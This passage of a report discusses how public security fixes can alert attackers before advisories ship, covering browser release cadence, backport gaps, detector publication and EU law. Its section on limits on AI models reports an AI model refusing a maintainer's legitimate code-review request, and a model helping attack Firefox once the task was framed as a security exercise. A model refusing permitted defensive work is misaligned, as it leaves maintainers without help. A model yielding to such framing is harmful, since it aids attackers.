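Embargoes also become harder to keep as more organisations join them. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* lists several that failed, including the one for the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre, during which a vendor quietly put fixes in a public repository before the agreed date. A short embargo among a few people, with the code kept private, still seems useful for a serious flaw, but a long one is harder to justify, particularly if the fix is already public.

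### Faster releases and automatic updates

Both major browsers have shortened the wait for a release. Firefox used to ship a major release every four weeks, with one scheduled smaller release in between. Meehan (2026) acknowledged in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* that finished fixes could wait weeks, and announced weekly release slots, which Mozilla may skip. In September 2026, Mozilla also moved to a major release every two weeks, according to *Transition in September 2026*.

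Chrome's patch gap fell from 35 days to 15 when Google began releasing security updates every two weeks, according to BetaNews' *Google is switching to weekly Chrome updates to boost security*. Google said that weekly updates would deliver fixes 3.5 days sooner on average. This is because a fix that is ready at a random time waits, on average, half the interval between updates, which is 7 days with updates every two weeks and 3.5 days with weekly ones.

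Rafa (2026) says in *Strengthening Chrome Enterprise Security* that Google is now testing two security releases a week. By the same arithmetic, that schedule would cut the average wait to 1.75 days. Each further increase in frequency saves less time, while every release still needs testing.

Epoch AI's attacks still succeeded against Firefox after it had moved to weekly releases. Ament and colleagues recommend moving fixes from test versions to the main release sooner and keeping them private until they are ready to ship. They also suggest that developers avoid fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them.

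A release also has to reach the user's machine. Google takes one or two days to assess, fix, test and release a patch for Chrome, according to 9to5Google (2026), but users may then delay restarting the browser. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) lists the restart as the last of five steps in the life of a security bug. Google aims to speed up all five, and is developing a way to replace parts of Chrome while it runs so that most updates won't need a full restart.

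Automatic updates reduce the need for alerts about individual fixes. Google's *Chrome Security Update FAQ* advises people to install every update immediately and not to use the release notes to decide which ones matter. One Chrome update in October 2026 contained 247 security fixes, according to Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), so a detector that picked out one of them would hardly change what a user should do. Google may also keep the bug reports that explain the flaws private until most users have the update, though the changed code is still visible.

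This approach works less well for libraries. Madhavapeddy points out that the maintainers of OCaml and Docker, unlike Google, don't control the machines that run their software. A library's new release protects people only after other developers include it in their products and users update those products. Xiao and colleagues worry most about medical devices, industrial control systems and other equipment that owners can update only at fixed times. Weekly releases would help little if those updates happen only twice a year.

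### Fixes missing from supported versions

Many projects maintain several versions of their software. When developers fix a flaw in the main code, they also have to copy the fix to the older versions they still support, which is called backporting. If they forget, users of those versions can install every update and still be vulnerable, while anyone who reads the main code can see the fix.

Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, calls these cases backport gaps. In an interview, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi described scanning public projects and getting thousands of results, some of them serious flaws in well-known software. The results probably include some mistakes, and Orca sells security products, but the cause is plausible. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, and small teams often neglect the automation that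 would copy fixes to those versions. Some projects have a label for fixes that need backporting but never use it.

Nisimi says the commits for these fixes usually referred to a GitHub security advisory, which made the most serious cases easy to find. An attacker could find them with a text search, without a detector that understands code.

Maintainers could run the same search on their own projects. Backporting fixes takes time, and a fix written for the latest code may not fit an older version. Supporting fewer versions would reduce the work, but it would force some users to upgrade sooner than they want.

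### Sending alerts only to people who can use them

A detector's owner can also keep its alerts private. Companies such as Veracode sell this kind of information to customers, who can then act before the public knows, but people who can't pay have to wait. Each added customer makes a leak more likely, and an attacker could become a customer.

Another option is to tell the project first, as Dunlap did, but this can require a lot of checking. In a recent pilot, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). The pilot dealt with AI bug reports, not silent fixes, but a detector's alerts would need the same kind of checking.

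Maintainers already know about most of their own fixes, so a private alert would be most useful for something they had missed, such as an ordinary repair that also closed a security hole or a supported version that still lacks the fix. They could then publish a release and an advisory together. They can rarely contact every affected user privately, because a free library's developers usually don't know who uses it.

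### Fewer flaws to fix

Xiao and colleagues argue that preventing flaws would be a more lasting fix than patching them faster. Many serious vulnerabilities come from memory errors, and memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. Google is moving some of Chrome's riskiest code to Rust and adding automatic checks to the older C++ code. Rewriting a large program takes years and can introduce new bugs, so developers usually start with the most dangerous parts.

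Memory safety wouldn't have prevented Log4Shell or the cohttp flaw, since Log4j is written in Java and cohttp in OCaml, and both languages already prevent most memory errors.

For now, the effort to find old flaws is producing many more fixes. Rafa reports that two recent Chrome versions fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. This makes Chrome safer for people who update. But if security fixes now make up a larger share of commits, a larger share of detectors' alerts will be correct, for attackers as well as defenders.

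### Limits on AI models

AI companies can train their models to refuse dangerous requests or reserve the strongest models for approved users. But when Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain cohttp, asked Claude Fable to examine its code, the model refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, complied. The refusal slowed down a defender and would not have stopped an attacker willing to switch models.

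Epoch AI's researchers met no refusals from Z.ai or any other provider when they used GLM 5.3 to attack Firefox. They had described the task as a security exercise, which a real attacker could also do. One refusal and one series of successful requests don't show how often safeguards work, but even strict safeguards wouldn't stop an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately.

Limits on access to the strongest models can still give defenders a head start, because open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. During that time, a company can let defenders use a stronger model before most attackers have anything similar. Ament and colleagues mention Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, which give defenders early access to find and fix flaws. The drawback is that somebody has to choose which defenders get access, and Madhavapeddy was not chosen.

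Fix detection is also harder to restrict than exploit writing. A maintainer checking for missing backports and an attacker looking for a target could both ask a model whether a commit repairs a security flaw, and the model may have no way to tell them apart.

### Publishing detectors and results

Researchers face a similar choice when they publish a detector. The CoLeFunDa developers' employer refused to share the code, which may have been a commercial decision rather than a precaution against misuse. The refusal made the results harder for others to check.

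Withholding code or trained weights would probably not stop a capable attacker, who could train a similar detector on public examples, as several teams did with VulFixMiner. Even in 2011, Barth and colleagues used a free, general-purpose program with its default settings and wrote that the attack required only basic programming knowledge.

A list of current findings is more dangerous, because attackers don't have to do the search themselves. Several researchers have therefore been careful about what they test and publish. Xiao and colleagues used only Firefox flaws whose fixes had been public for at least 90 days. Ament and colleagues published their summary three days after Mozilla released a fix for the flaw they had reported. Nisimi said it felt bad to share the results of the backport search. But Lim's tracker is public, so attackers can read it too.

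Researchers could still test early warning live with these precautions in place. They could run a detector on new commits and keep its findings private until the advisories appear, to avoid helping attackers.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for digital products sold in the EU. Under the Act as adopted, most of these requirements apply from December 2027. They fall mainly on manufacturers, so volunteers who publish free code without selling it are generally exempt.

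Manufacturers must publicly disclose fixed vulnerabilities "once a security update has been made available", according to *Annex I, Part II, Req 4*, an unofficial guide that quotes the Act. They must describe the flaw, its severity and its possible effects, identify the affected products, and help users fix the problem. In limited, justified cases, they may delay disclosure until users have had a chance to install the update.

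This rule could shorten the wait between release and advisory. It wouldn't shorten the time between a public commit and the release, because the duty starts only when the update is available. It would also leave out many free libraries unless a manufacturer includes them in a product.

Another rule could make fixes easier to spot. Manufacturers must provide security updates separately from new features where technically feasible, according to *Annex I, Part II, Req 2*, from the same guide. This should encourage users to update sooner, because they can install a fix without accepting other changes. But if an update contains only security fixes, an attacker knows that every change in it is worth studying. Apache's advice to hide a fix in a general code clean-up would be less effective if the manufacturer had to ship that fix separately.

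The Act also requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024, *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act*). These reports go to the authorities, not directly to the public. A detector's alert about a silent fix would not trigger this duty by itself, because it indicates that a flaw may exist, not that anyone has exploited it.
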